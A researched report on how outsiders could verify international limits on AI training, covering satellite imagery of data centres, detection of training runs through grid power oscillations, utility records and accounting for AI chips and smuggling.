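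Images occasionally reveal a site the researchers didn't know about. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. They found these by chance in a place where they already expected data centres, not through a systematic search. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) likewise describes finding candidate sites through public sources and earlier research, and confirming their details with permits, company documents and satellite images.

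Coverage has nevertheless grown quickly. In November 2025 the database contained 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026 its estimated share had reached 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The researchers calculate this share using estimates of worldwide chip sales, so errors in those estimates affect the result.

The rest of the world's capacity isn't necessarily hidden. The researchers give priority to large sites and leave out most of those that opened before 2024. They also note that many data centres below 100 megawatts get little publicity and could together hold a substantial amount of computing. The 46 percent figure therefore measures how much a small group has documented in an industry that often advertises its projects, and it is weak evidence of how many secret sites the same group would find.

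The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can be too generic, and describes automatic detection as largely conceptual. At $15 per square kilometre, photographing a country the size of China once in sharp detail would cost about $144 million. A major power has its own satellites and could spend less by first looking for new clearings in free images, then taking sharper pictures of those near high-capacity power lines. Its analysts would still have to distinguish data centres from factories and warehouses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite detection of data-centre construction as highly feasible within a year, but warns that images may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings and are unlikely to distinguish AI data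 centres from ordinary ones.

### Horinger, a site in China

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test of the method because China is less open about such projects than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined sharp commercial satellite images of the site's three zones, which all contain nearly identical three-storey buildings.

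In the West and South zones, the AI buildings had dense cooling equipment. In the North zone, one roof had three cooling towers and several small chillers, while the building next to it had no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. Images can thus help to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. The evidence is indirect, however, because dense cooling indicates dense electricity use, and a cryptocurrency mine may need it too.

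The cooling model put the total IT capacity of the four remaining buildings at 286 megawatts. To find out which were running, the researchers looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured "ghosts" around the fans. The ghosts appear because many satellites record each colour of light at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade is in a different position in each colour. By August 2026 three of the Horinger buildings showed signs of operation, and the researchers expected the fourth to start in December. They also looked for ghosts at an American site, and Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* mentions cars parked at the entrances there as well.

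The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about monitoring finished sites, because it expects vehicles to be almost the only visible sign of activity. Moving fans are better evidence than cars, which show only that staff are present. Some sites also pollute the air when they run. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports a satellite measurement of the exhaust from the gas power plant that supplies Colossus 2.

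The rest of the Horinger estimate relies mainly on sources other than satellite images. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has servers designed for training and running large models. Reports put rack occupancy in the surrounding development zone at about 76 percent, so Epoch AI lowered its power estimate for the three operating buildings to 170 megawatts. Estimates of Huawei's chip sales suggest that the buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Company disclosures imply that a 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100.

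The result is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide, but even the top of it is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's estimated capacity. This comparison assumes that the chips are Huawei's own, not more efficient Nvidia chips.

Horinger was also easy to find. Work on the land began after an official ceremony in October 2023, and the local government later announced that one of the buildings had passed a completion step. The site is good evidence that outsiders can measure a known data centre in China, but not that they would discover a secret one. Ownership can be uncertain even at a known site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another campus in Inner Mongolia and describes its chips as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

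### Checking owners' claims at Ajman and Colossus

Images are especially useful for checking what an owner has announced, because the analyst knows where to look and what should be there. The Federation of American Scientists did this for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports the claim, showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil.

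The next claim was less accurate. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern end. The metal supports were only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the report acknowledges, but it also delayed the opening. It had first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, and in April it moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026.

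The second case study is the original Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, built by the AI company xAI. In 2024 the local utility published a satellite photograph with labels marking an 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. A later image shows a third substation about as big as the second, so the report estimates that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This agrees with the utility's statement in May 2025 that it was building a substation to meet xAI's request for another 150 megawatts.

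Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much rougher. For Colossus, they ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. The Federation of American Scientists considers this consistent with the published figure, but a range that wide could fit many other figures too. It would still expose an owner who claimed to be running a 50-megawatt site.

Photographs of Colossus also exposed a violation. The permits available to xAI covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but pictures taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. According to the report, a satellite could have revealed the extra turbines too. This matters for international monitoring because a government can't normally fly a survey aircraft over another country without permission.

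### The dispute over what satellites can establish

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. They thought it was hard to determine the number of chips, their type or a site's power use from the images. In reply, the Federation of American Scientists concedes that satellites can't see hardware indoors, but maintains that analysts can still use the images to verify buildings and construction progress and to make broad estimates of capacity.

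The cooling model has weakened the objection about power, at least for sites with visible fans. The objection about chips still stands, because the chip type in both the Omaha and Horinger estimates comes from ownership or sales data. A photograph taken before the roof goes on may help with the number of chips, since the foundations can show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. The reply is not a fully independent assessment of the method, because its author had helped analyse the images for Epoch AI's database.

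How well an international limit on training could be checked from orbit depends on how the limit measures size. Inspectors could check a limit on a site's electrical capacity fairly well if the site had ordinary cooling and the limit left a margin for error. A limit on the number of H100-equivalents would be much harder to check, because the Omaha buildings show that the computing capacity behind identical power figures can nearly triple within about two years.

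### Construction as a warning

A large data centre takes a year or more to build, so other governments can respond before it starts to operate, whereas seismometers register a nuclear test only after the bomb has gone off. In November 2025 Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, though the shortest time was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The first building opened 20 months after land clearing began at Horinger, and more than 28 months after it began at Omaha. Because construction lasts so long, missing an image to cloud cover rarely matters.

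Satellite images can show construction long before they show that the building is a data centre. Cleared land might become a factory, a warehouse or a housing estate. In May 2024 the future site at Ajman held little more than temporary storage units and two fenced construction yards, and Khazna had not yet announced the location. The cooling equipment that identifies a data centre tends to arrive late. At Omaha's second building, three cooling towers were in place in late July 2024, and the researchers judged the building operational less than four months later. At the third building, about eight months passed between the first visible fans and the estimated opening. A government that recognised a secret site only by its cooling equipment would therefore have only months to react.

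Forecasts of when a site will open are uncertain too. In November 2025 Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is close to its present estimate. It also expected Prometheus to pass one gigawatt of total power in May 2026. At the end of November Prometheus had 676 megawatts of IT power, so its total would reach a gigawatt only if its overhead were near the top of the usual range.

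A developer could shorten the warning time from satellite images by putting its computers in an existing industrial building, although it would still have to add power and cooling equipment for a large run. The images also give warning only of new capacity, because the owner of a finished site can begin a forbidden training run without changing anything a satellite camera would record.

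## Electricity: power swings that travel through a grid

A training run that isn't visible in satellite photographs may still show up in the site's electricity demand. Chips that train a model together raise and lower their power use at the same time, so the whole site's demand can rise and fall every few seconds for weeks. A grid can carry these swings across half a continent, which makes them the closest thing to a seismic wave that training produces. But they stop at the edge of the grid, and grid companies want data centres to get rid of them.

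### Why a site's demand swings

In each training step, the chips first calculate, and an H100 chip draws close to its maximum of 700 watts. They then exchange results, and a chip that is only waiting may draw as little as 100 watts. Because the chips are synchronised, their power use rises and falls almost together. In an ordinary data centre, millions of small, unrelated jobs start and stop at different times, so their power swings mostly cancel out.

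Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, calculate the largest swing that a site could produce:

swing = number of chips × (full power − idle power) / efficiency

The efficiency is the share of the grid's power that reaches the chips, and is assumed to be 0.9. For 100,000 H100s, the formula gives a swing of 66.7 megawatts. Real swings are smaller because chips rarely drop all the way to idle power and don't all switch at exactly the same time. Developers can also reduce the swings by having chips exchange some of their data while they calculate. Estimates of the drop differ widely. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume an average of 30 percent, while *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second.

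A training step usually takes one to ten seconds, so the swing has a frequency of 0.1 to 1 hertz (cycles per second). Faster flickers of roughly 5 to 59 hertz can occur within the calculation phase. Demand also drops at less regular intervals of a few minutes, when the chips pause to save a copy of the model or restart after a fault.

### How a grid carries the swing

An interconnection is an electricity grid whose generators all turn in step, often across many states or countries. In North America, the generators produce current that alternates 60 times a second. When demand jumps at one site, the nearest generators supply the extra energy from the momentum of their heavy rotors, which slow slightly. Generators farther away then send power and slow down too, and the disturbance crosses the whole interconnection within seconds.

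A forced oscillation is a rhythmic swing in a grid's power or frequency caused by one machine or load. How far it spreads depends on how fast it repeats. Generators in distant regions behave somewhat like weights joined by springs, with natural frequencies at which they swing against each other. If a load's power draw varies at one of these frequencies, the swing grows and spreads, an effect called resonance. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) lists the main natural frequencies of three grids. The last column gives the length of training step that would match each frequency.

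| Interconnection | Natural frequencies, hertz | Matching training step, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.16–0.33 | 3.0–6.3 |
| Western | 0.24–0.42 | 2.4–4.2 |
| Texas | 0.60–0.75 | 1.3–1.7 |

All three ranges lie within the usual one to ten seconds, so a training run could resonate with any of these grids.

### A faulty turbine in Florida

The best evidence that one site can make a whole interconnection oscillate comes from a power station in Florida. On 11 January 2019, a bad connection gave a steam turbine's controls a false voltage reading, and the controls closed and reopened the steam valves about every four seconds. The turbine's output swung by about 200 megawatts at 0.25 hertz, which matched a natural frequency of the Eastern Interconnection. Power swings of about 50 megawatts reached New England. The oscillation lasted 18 minutes, until the plant's staff shut the turbine down.

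Sensors across the eastern United States also measured how far the timing of the alternating current shifted back and forth. The shift was 9.3 degrees in Miami, 3.4 near Atlanta, 1.8 in coastal Virginia and 2.2 in upstate New York. It was larger in New York than in Virginia, although New York is farther from the source, because a grid's natural oscillations are stronger in some places than in others. An observer therefore can't work out the distance to a source from the strength of the swing alone.

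A large data centre could produce a swing of the same size. 200 megawatts corresponds to 300,000 H100s by Chaudhary and colleagues' formula, and the largest sites have several times that capacity. But the Florida turbine was in a part of the grid that responds strongly at 0.25 hertz, and it happened to oscillate at that frequency. A training run in a different location, or with power swings at a different frequency, might be much harder to detect from far away.

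### Simulated training runs

Several research groups have simulated training runs on model grids. Ko and Zhu modelled the western North American grid with 179 connection points and the north-eastern grid with 140. They assumed that training steps repeat at 0.5 to 1.5 hertz and vary in length by about 10 percent. Oscillations grew stronger when the data centres' rhythms were closer together and when individual sites were larger. Spreading the data centres across the grid could also strengthen the oscillations, because the sites then drove more of the grid's natural oscillations.

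Chaudhary and colleagues used a standard model of New England's grid with 39 connection points, ten generators and 6.1 gigawatts of demand. The model has one oscillation between regions, at 0.6 hertz, which a training step of 1.67 seconds would match. They calculated how many H100s could train at that rhythm before the grid's frequency strayed by more than 0.05 hertz. The limit rose from 66,900 chips with light damping to 222,900 with strong damping, where damping is the rate at which an oscillation dies away by itself. Changing the length of the training step by less than a second made the effect 7.4 times smaller.

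Resonance also enlarges the power swing. The main component of the swing from 100,000 H100s has an amplitude of about 25 megawatts. With light damping, Chaudhary and colleagues' formula gives an amplitude of about 270 megawatts on the lines between the two regions. This would make the run easier to detect from a distance, but it would also endanger the grid. The developer could avoid the resonance with a small change to the software.

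Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, analysed three test systems. They found that some locations produce much larger oscillations than others, and that a large enough swing can make an otherwise stable grid unstable. They also studied two data centres with the same rhythm. If each alone would produce an oscillation of amplitude *a* at some distant point, the two together produce:

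combined amplitude = 2*a* × |cos(φ/2)|

Here φ is the difference in timing between the two oscillations when they arrive. With no difference, the amplitude doubles. At 180 degrees, the two cancel out, and a sensor at that point would register nothing, though a sensor elsewhere might detect an oscillation.

These results are all simulated, and the New England model is much smaller than the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that New England belongs to. PJM, which operates in all or part of 13 eastern states, runs only part of that grid, yet it supplied about 100 gigawatts on one July morning in 2026. The same data centre would probably disturb the real grid much less than it disturbs the model.

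### Recordings near data centres

Real training runs produce the predicted rhythm. Dominion Energy, the main electricity company in Virginia, has recorded the demand of an AI training site for more than a year. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a cycle of about 0.40 hertz in these records, or one training step every 2.5 seconds. The cycle was at first mistaken for a fault in the grid's stability. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (2026) adds that the pattern changes abruptly every few days, perhaps because the developer starts a new job or changes its settings.

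These recordings come from instruments at the site's connection to the grid. They show that the signal leaves the building, but not that anyone could detect it several states away. The signal's frequency of 0.40 hertz is also above the Eastern Interconnection's main natural range, so the resonance that carried the Florida oscillation probably didn't help carry this signal.

Some oscillations near data centres have causes other than training. Dominion also recorded one at 14.7 to 14.8 hertz in an area of northern Virginia with many data centres. One episode lasted about two hours, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the behaviour persisted for several months. Engineers traced it to a single campus. The owner confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its battery backup units, so the machines inside could have been doing any kind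 of computing.

### The disconnection of 22 July 2026

The largest data-centre event on record was a sudden drop in demand rather than an oscillation, and it began with a power-line fault, not with training. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor came loose on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. The grid's protective equipment isolated the fault correctly, but nearby data centres reacted to the disturbed voltage by switching to backup power. About 2,970 megawatts of demand left the grid at first, which raised the voltage and led roughly another 1,100 megawatts to leave, the American Public Power Association reported. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts in its preliminary findings.

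With so much less demand, the generators sped up and the grid's frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. Ting Labs, which runs a network of 1.4 million electrical sensors on customers' premises, says sensors thousands of miles away registered the change. Large voltage changes occurred mostly in northern Virginia and Maryland. An observer could therefore detect the event from frequency readings anywhere in the interconnection and use voltage readings to locate it roughly.

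The event is good evidence that a sudden change of several gigawatts reaches the far edges of a grid, but weak evidence about training, because even a large run's power swings are much smaller. If the response were proportional, a swing of 66.7 megawatts would move the frequency by only about 0.0016 hertz. This figure is rough because resonance could make the response much larger, while demand that reverses every few seconds gives the grid less time to respond.

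Unlike a single disturbance, a training run's power swings repeat, so they become easier to separate from random noise the longer a sensor records. For a perfectly regular swing, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the recording time, so a day's data gives a ratio almost five times as high as an hour's. If the length of the training steps varies by 10 percent, as Ko and Zhu assume, the signal spreads over a range of frequencies and a longer recording helps much less.

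### Finding the source

In 2019, grid operators noticed the Florida oscillation quickly, but most of their tools failed to locate its source, which they did not confirm until several hours after the oscillation had stopped. The telephone hotline between the control centres was also out of order, so operators rang each other one by one and passed on some false information.

Newer systems measure the direction in which an oscillation's energy flows. *Cloud-Based Oscillation Monitoring* (Follum, 2026) describes one that grid operators have tested in the eastern United States. It uses phasor measurement units, which measure the grid's voltage and current many times a second against a common clock. The software first searches for a frequency that stands out from the noise at many places. It then calculates how much energy at that frequency flows through the lines between regions. The source should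 be in the region with the largest net export of that energy. Analysts need measurements from inside that region to narrow the location to one site.

The daily reports include oscillations of 2 megawatts or more, and operators get an immediate warning above 10 megawatts. One swing of 25 megawatts at 0.1 hertz lasted only 90 seconds but exceeded 2 megawatts at nine locations. Another, of 7 megawatts at about 1.1 hertz, came from a known problem at a power plant and did not spread widely.

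These figures allow a rough estimate of the smallest detectable run. About a quarter of the Florida swing reached New England. If the same share of a training run's swing arrived, the swing would have to be about 8 megawatts at the site for 2 megawatts to be left. In Chaudhary and colleagues' model, each H100 contributes about half a kilowatt at the main frequency, so the run would need about 16,000 H100s, the number that trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest models of 2024. But the estimate assumes that the swings keep a steady rhythm, that this rhythm matches a natural frequency of the grid, and that no equipment smooths the site's demand.

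### What the sensors miss

Phasor measurement units reliably measure the slow swings of training steps but not faster flickers. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) tested the units' limits for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*. The technical standard guarantees accuracy only up to 2 or 5 hertz, depending on the type of unit. Above that, the unit's filters weaken the signal because they are designed to isolate the grid's normal 60-hertz current.

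The number of measurements a unit reports each second sets a second limit. A unit that reports 30 times a second can't correctly represent anything faster than 15 hertz. A faster oscillation can appear at a false frequency:

false frequency = |true frequency − *n* × reports per second|

Here *n* is the whole number that brings the result below the limit. An oscillation of 23 hertz would appear at |23 − 30| = 7 hertz. A similar shift occurred in Texas in October 2024, when a large cryptocurrency mine's demand oscillated by 50 megawatts at about 23 hertz, but the phasor data showed only 25 megawatts at about 7.5 hertz. Engineers learned the true values from a fault recorder at the same place, which stores the electrical waveform itself.

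Reporting more often helps only partly. In a laboratory test, a commercial unit sending 60 reports a second lost 72 percent of a 27-hertz oscillation in one setting and nearly all of it in another. Waveform recorders avoid the problem but produce far more data. In a trial at 66 substations, Dominion collected about 3.9 terabytes a day and needed several hours to send the data to its central servers.

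### Where the signal stops

An interconnection can cross national borders. The Eastern Interconnection includes much of eastern Canada, and the monitoring system that Follum describes treats New Brunswick as one of its regions. A Canadian sensor could therefore detect a strong enough oscillation from the United States without American permission. The same is true in the continental European grid, which stretches from Portugal to Ukraine.

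Power swings generally stay within one interconnection. Swings in Virginia's grid don't reach Europe, and swings in Inner Mongolia's don't reach North America. Some neighbouring grids exchange power through direct-current links, but the equipment at each end controls the flow and does not normally pass on the other grid's swings. A country can monitor a nuclear test from its own territory because seismic waves travel through rock, but to monitor a rival's training runs through the grid, it would usually need sensors inside the rival's interconnection.

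These sensors can be simple. Ting Labs' network measures frequency on customers' premises, so an embassy could in principle measure it too, just as a detector in Pyongyang could pick up krypton from Yongbyon. Several consulates in different cities could compare the strength of an oscillation. But they could not measure energy flow along the main transmission lines, which the best method of finding the source requires.

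### Why the swings are disappearing

Data centres can remove the signal. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that keeps chips busy during the exchange phase, using up to 800 watts so that demand stays level. It eliminated the pulses from training on a large working cluster. The method wastes electricity. If an H100 draws 100 watts for a fifth of each step and 700 watts for the rest, keeping it at 700 throughout raises its average power use from 580 to 700 watts, about a fifth. Real drops are shallower, so the waste would usually be smaller.

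Batteries and capacitors waste less and need to store little energy. With a swing of 66.7 megawatts, a step of 2.5 seconds and the same one-fifth pause, levelling the demand takes about 7.4 kilowatt-hours of storage, roughly an eighth of an electric car's battery. Absorbing the energy fast enough is difficult, because the equipment would have to take in more than 50 megawatts for half a second in every step.

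Grid companies are starting to demand smoother loads. Chatterjee and colleagues list four sets of proposed limits:

| Company or grid | Main proposed limits on swings |
|---|---|
| American Transmission Company | 25 megawatts for repeated changes faster than every 5 seconds |
| ERCOT (Texas) | 10 megawatts for repeated changes within 5 seconds |
| Long Island | 10 megawatts at 1–5 hertz, 3.5 megawatts at 5–55 hertz |
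| Alberta | 16 kilowatts in any tenth of a second |

Without smoothing, the power swings from 100,000 H100s could reach almost seven times the Texas limit. If a site kept to that limit and a quarter of its swing reached a distant region, only 2.5 megawatts would arrive, barely enough to appear in the eastern monitoring system's daily reports. Under the Alberta limit, there would be almost nothing to detect.

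In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), about data centres and similar loads. NERC told grid planners to identify areas where such loads could make the grid unstable and to prepare remedies. This makes data centres more likely to smooth their demand, although the alert does not order them to and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. In July, the US energy regulator ordered NERC to write enforceable standards and submit the first of them by the end of 2026.

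A data centre that has its own power plant and no connection to the grid sends no power swings into the grid, although satellites may detect the plant's exhaust.

This is a serious weakness compared with detecting nuclear tests. Muffling a nuclear explosion is risky and requires a huge cavity, which a tester has no innocent reason to dig. Honest developers will also smooth the power draw of their training runs, because this protects the grid and complies with its rules, so the absence of a swing will not be suspicious.

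### Utility records

Smoothing a site's demand doesn't reduce the total electricity it uses, which the utility's meter still records. A meter reading can set a rough ceiling on the size of a training run. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts for 90 days, enough to run about 83,000 H100-equivalents at 1.2 kilowatts each, including cooling. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, they would do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly seven times the amount used to train Llama 3 405B. With chips as inefficient as those at Horinger, the ceiling would be less than half as high. The actual run could be much smaller, since the meter reading also includes electricity used for the site's other work.

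Utilities may soon hold more revealing information. NERC wants planners to collect each site's expected minimum and maximum demand, how fast that demand can change, and how much of it goes to computers rather than cooling. It also wants them to record whether the site is used for training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing, with percentages if it has several uses. A change of use should trigger a new review. NERC also asks transmission companies to install recorders that run continuously. However, owners report their own sites' uses, and NERC found that most companies did not yet have adequate procedures for handling such loads.

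Records from several sites could also reveal a training run that a developer has divided among them. The sites would have to work through the same steps together, so their demand would rise and fall in the same rhythm, as *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains. SCADA, the system utilities use for routine monitoring and control, usually provides readings only every one to five seconds, according to Chatterjee and colleagues. To follow a training step of 2.5 seconds, a utility would need a reading at least every 1.25 seconds, so many existing records are too coarse for short steps. Smoothing would hide the shared rhythm too.

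Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. This is true of estimates from satellite images, but not of utility records, which a foreign government can obtain only with the host's help or by spying. Even in North America, confidentiality rules protect the information that companies give NERC. A national regulator could change those rules and use the records to enforce a limit on its own developers. A treaty between rival states would have to require each side to hand over the records of its large sites and cover private power plants, whose output may never pass through a utility's meter. If a state owns the utility, the other side might not trust the records without its own meter at the site.

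## Chips: counting what is made and where it goes

A utility can measure a data centre's power demand only once the chips are running. A chip in a crate draws no power and gives off no heat or radiation, so no instrument can detect it from a distance. Outsiders therefore track chips by accounting. They estimate how many the factories made, find out who received them, and try to explain where the rest went.

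*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring both chips and data centres but says chip tracking will probably be more reliable. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and a developer could spread a training run over many of them, but all the chips come through a narrow supply chain.

### A narrow supply chain

A finished AI chip contains logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply the dies with data. Advanced packaging joins them on a base with thousands of very fine wires. Koopmanschap and Barten list the few companies that dominate each step.

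| Step | Companies |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan), almost all |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale |

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that because there are so few factories, monitors could follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre, and governments could halt production wherever tracking failed. They think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible for now because it would have to be so large and complex.

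China's chip industry is a bigger gap in the count than secret factories. The Chinese company SMIC makes logic dies without ASML's most advanced machines, and another, CXMT, is expanding its production of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Monitors who covered only the companies in the table would miss part of this production, so a complete tracking system would need China's participation.

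Components can also go unrecorded. When engineers took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. An accounting system would therefore have to cover memory stacks and logic dies as well as finished chips.

### Estimating sales and owners

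Chip companies rarely publish exact sales figures, so researchers often start with revenue:

number of chips = revenue from chips / average price

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines this method with company statements and press reports. Most of its 90 percent intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Its figures are most reliable for Nvidia, which has disclosed the most, and least reliable for Amazon's own chips.

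Components provide a check on these totals. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, for example, so eight million stacks are enough for at most a million Blackwells. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how Epoch compares the number of components implied by its estimates of chip sales with industry estimates of component supply.

Epoch AI then divides the chips among their owners. Nvidia has said that its five largest customers account for slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI splits that share using analysts' estimates and the customers' own spending. For xAI, it uses the estimated capacity of the company's buildings instead. Its estimate of the chips owned by CoreWeave, a large cloud company, implies revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. This is encouraging, but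 CoreWeave is an easy case because it is a listed company that publishes its power capacity and chip numbers.

Customs records help show where the chips went. Epoch AI relies on the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is higher by number of chips, about 18 percent, because many of its chips are less powerful.

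### The chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced most of the world's leading AI chips to the companies that own them. At the end of 2025, these chips had the computing power of 20.2 million H100s, and Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips was smaller because many are faster than an H100.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents |
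|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Others, known and unknown | 3.36 |

Epoch AI estimates the first row at 71 percent of the total. The first three rows add up to the 15.7 million. Epoch AI attributes the 1.12 million to China as a whole, not to individual companies. Small cloud companies may own most of the "others", some of them through government-supported projects in countries such as Canada and France. Tesla has said it had about 120,000.

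Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They take this as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The figure is a judgement, since nobody has checked the 3.36 million owner by owner.

A million H100-equivalents is about the capacity of Stargate Abilene in November 2026. A cluster of that size would need some 800 megawatts for its computing hardware, so it would also have to escape notice in satellite images. Smaller secret runs are much harder to rule out. Ten thousand H100s, only 1 percent of the unexplained chips, can do 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

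The limit also holds only if a violator uses only chips without a known owner. A government could order a company to move some of its recorded chips to a secret site without changing the ownership figures. Epoch AI's database of data centres covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so the location of most chips is less well documented than their ownership.

The stock has grown a great deal since the end of 2025. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would by itself more than double it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's chips added another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If the share that nobody can trace has stayed at about 5 percent, it now amounts to more than 2 million H100-equivalents.

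Rapid growth in the number of chips would make it easier to start tracking them late. If monitors had tracked every new chip since January 2026, chips made before then would already be less than half of the total. This advantage would disappear if an agreement also stopped production, because the old chips would then remain a large share of the stock for years.

### Measurement error in plutonium and in chips

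Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for plutonium and uranium. For each period they calculate:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of material that appears to be missing is rarely zero, even when nothing has been stolen, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard error of its material balance is 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. That is ten times the 8 kilograms needed for a first bomb. If inspectors accept false alarms in 5 percent of years without a theft, they have a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft only when it reaches about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kilograms. Measurement error could hide a much smaller theft, so inspectors also use cameras and seals.

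The same problem affects the chip estimates. A 5 percent error in a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about a million, as much as the unexplained remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI found an error of this size in its own estimates. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "others", which had inflated the world total by about a million.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Epoch AI's errors arise mainly because it has to estimate chip counts from revenue and prices. An official system could be almost exact if it had the makers' sales records and inspectors who could count the chips on site.

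A missing chip might still just be in a warehouse. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which the ownership figures leave out, and chips can take weeks or months to get from a server maker to a working data centre. Chips also wear out, and Epoch AI's totals do not subtract retired ones. Under an agreement, an owner could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere, unless inspectors checked the chips reported as broken.

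### What smuggling reveals about the records

American export controls provide a real-world test of chip accounting. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing capacity.

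Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. The first starts with known cases of chips that left legal supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it for undetected smuggling. They assumed investigators had probably found about a quarter of the trade, but possibly as little as 10 percent or as much as 80 percent. This method gave 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, which gives 700,000.

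The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks, because they share some cases and the detection rate is a guess that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other published estimates overlap with Epoch AI's but are not independent either. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, based its estimate of 452,000 on earlier work that also inspired Epoch AI's second method.

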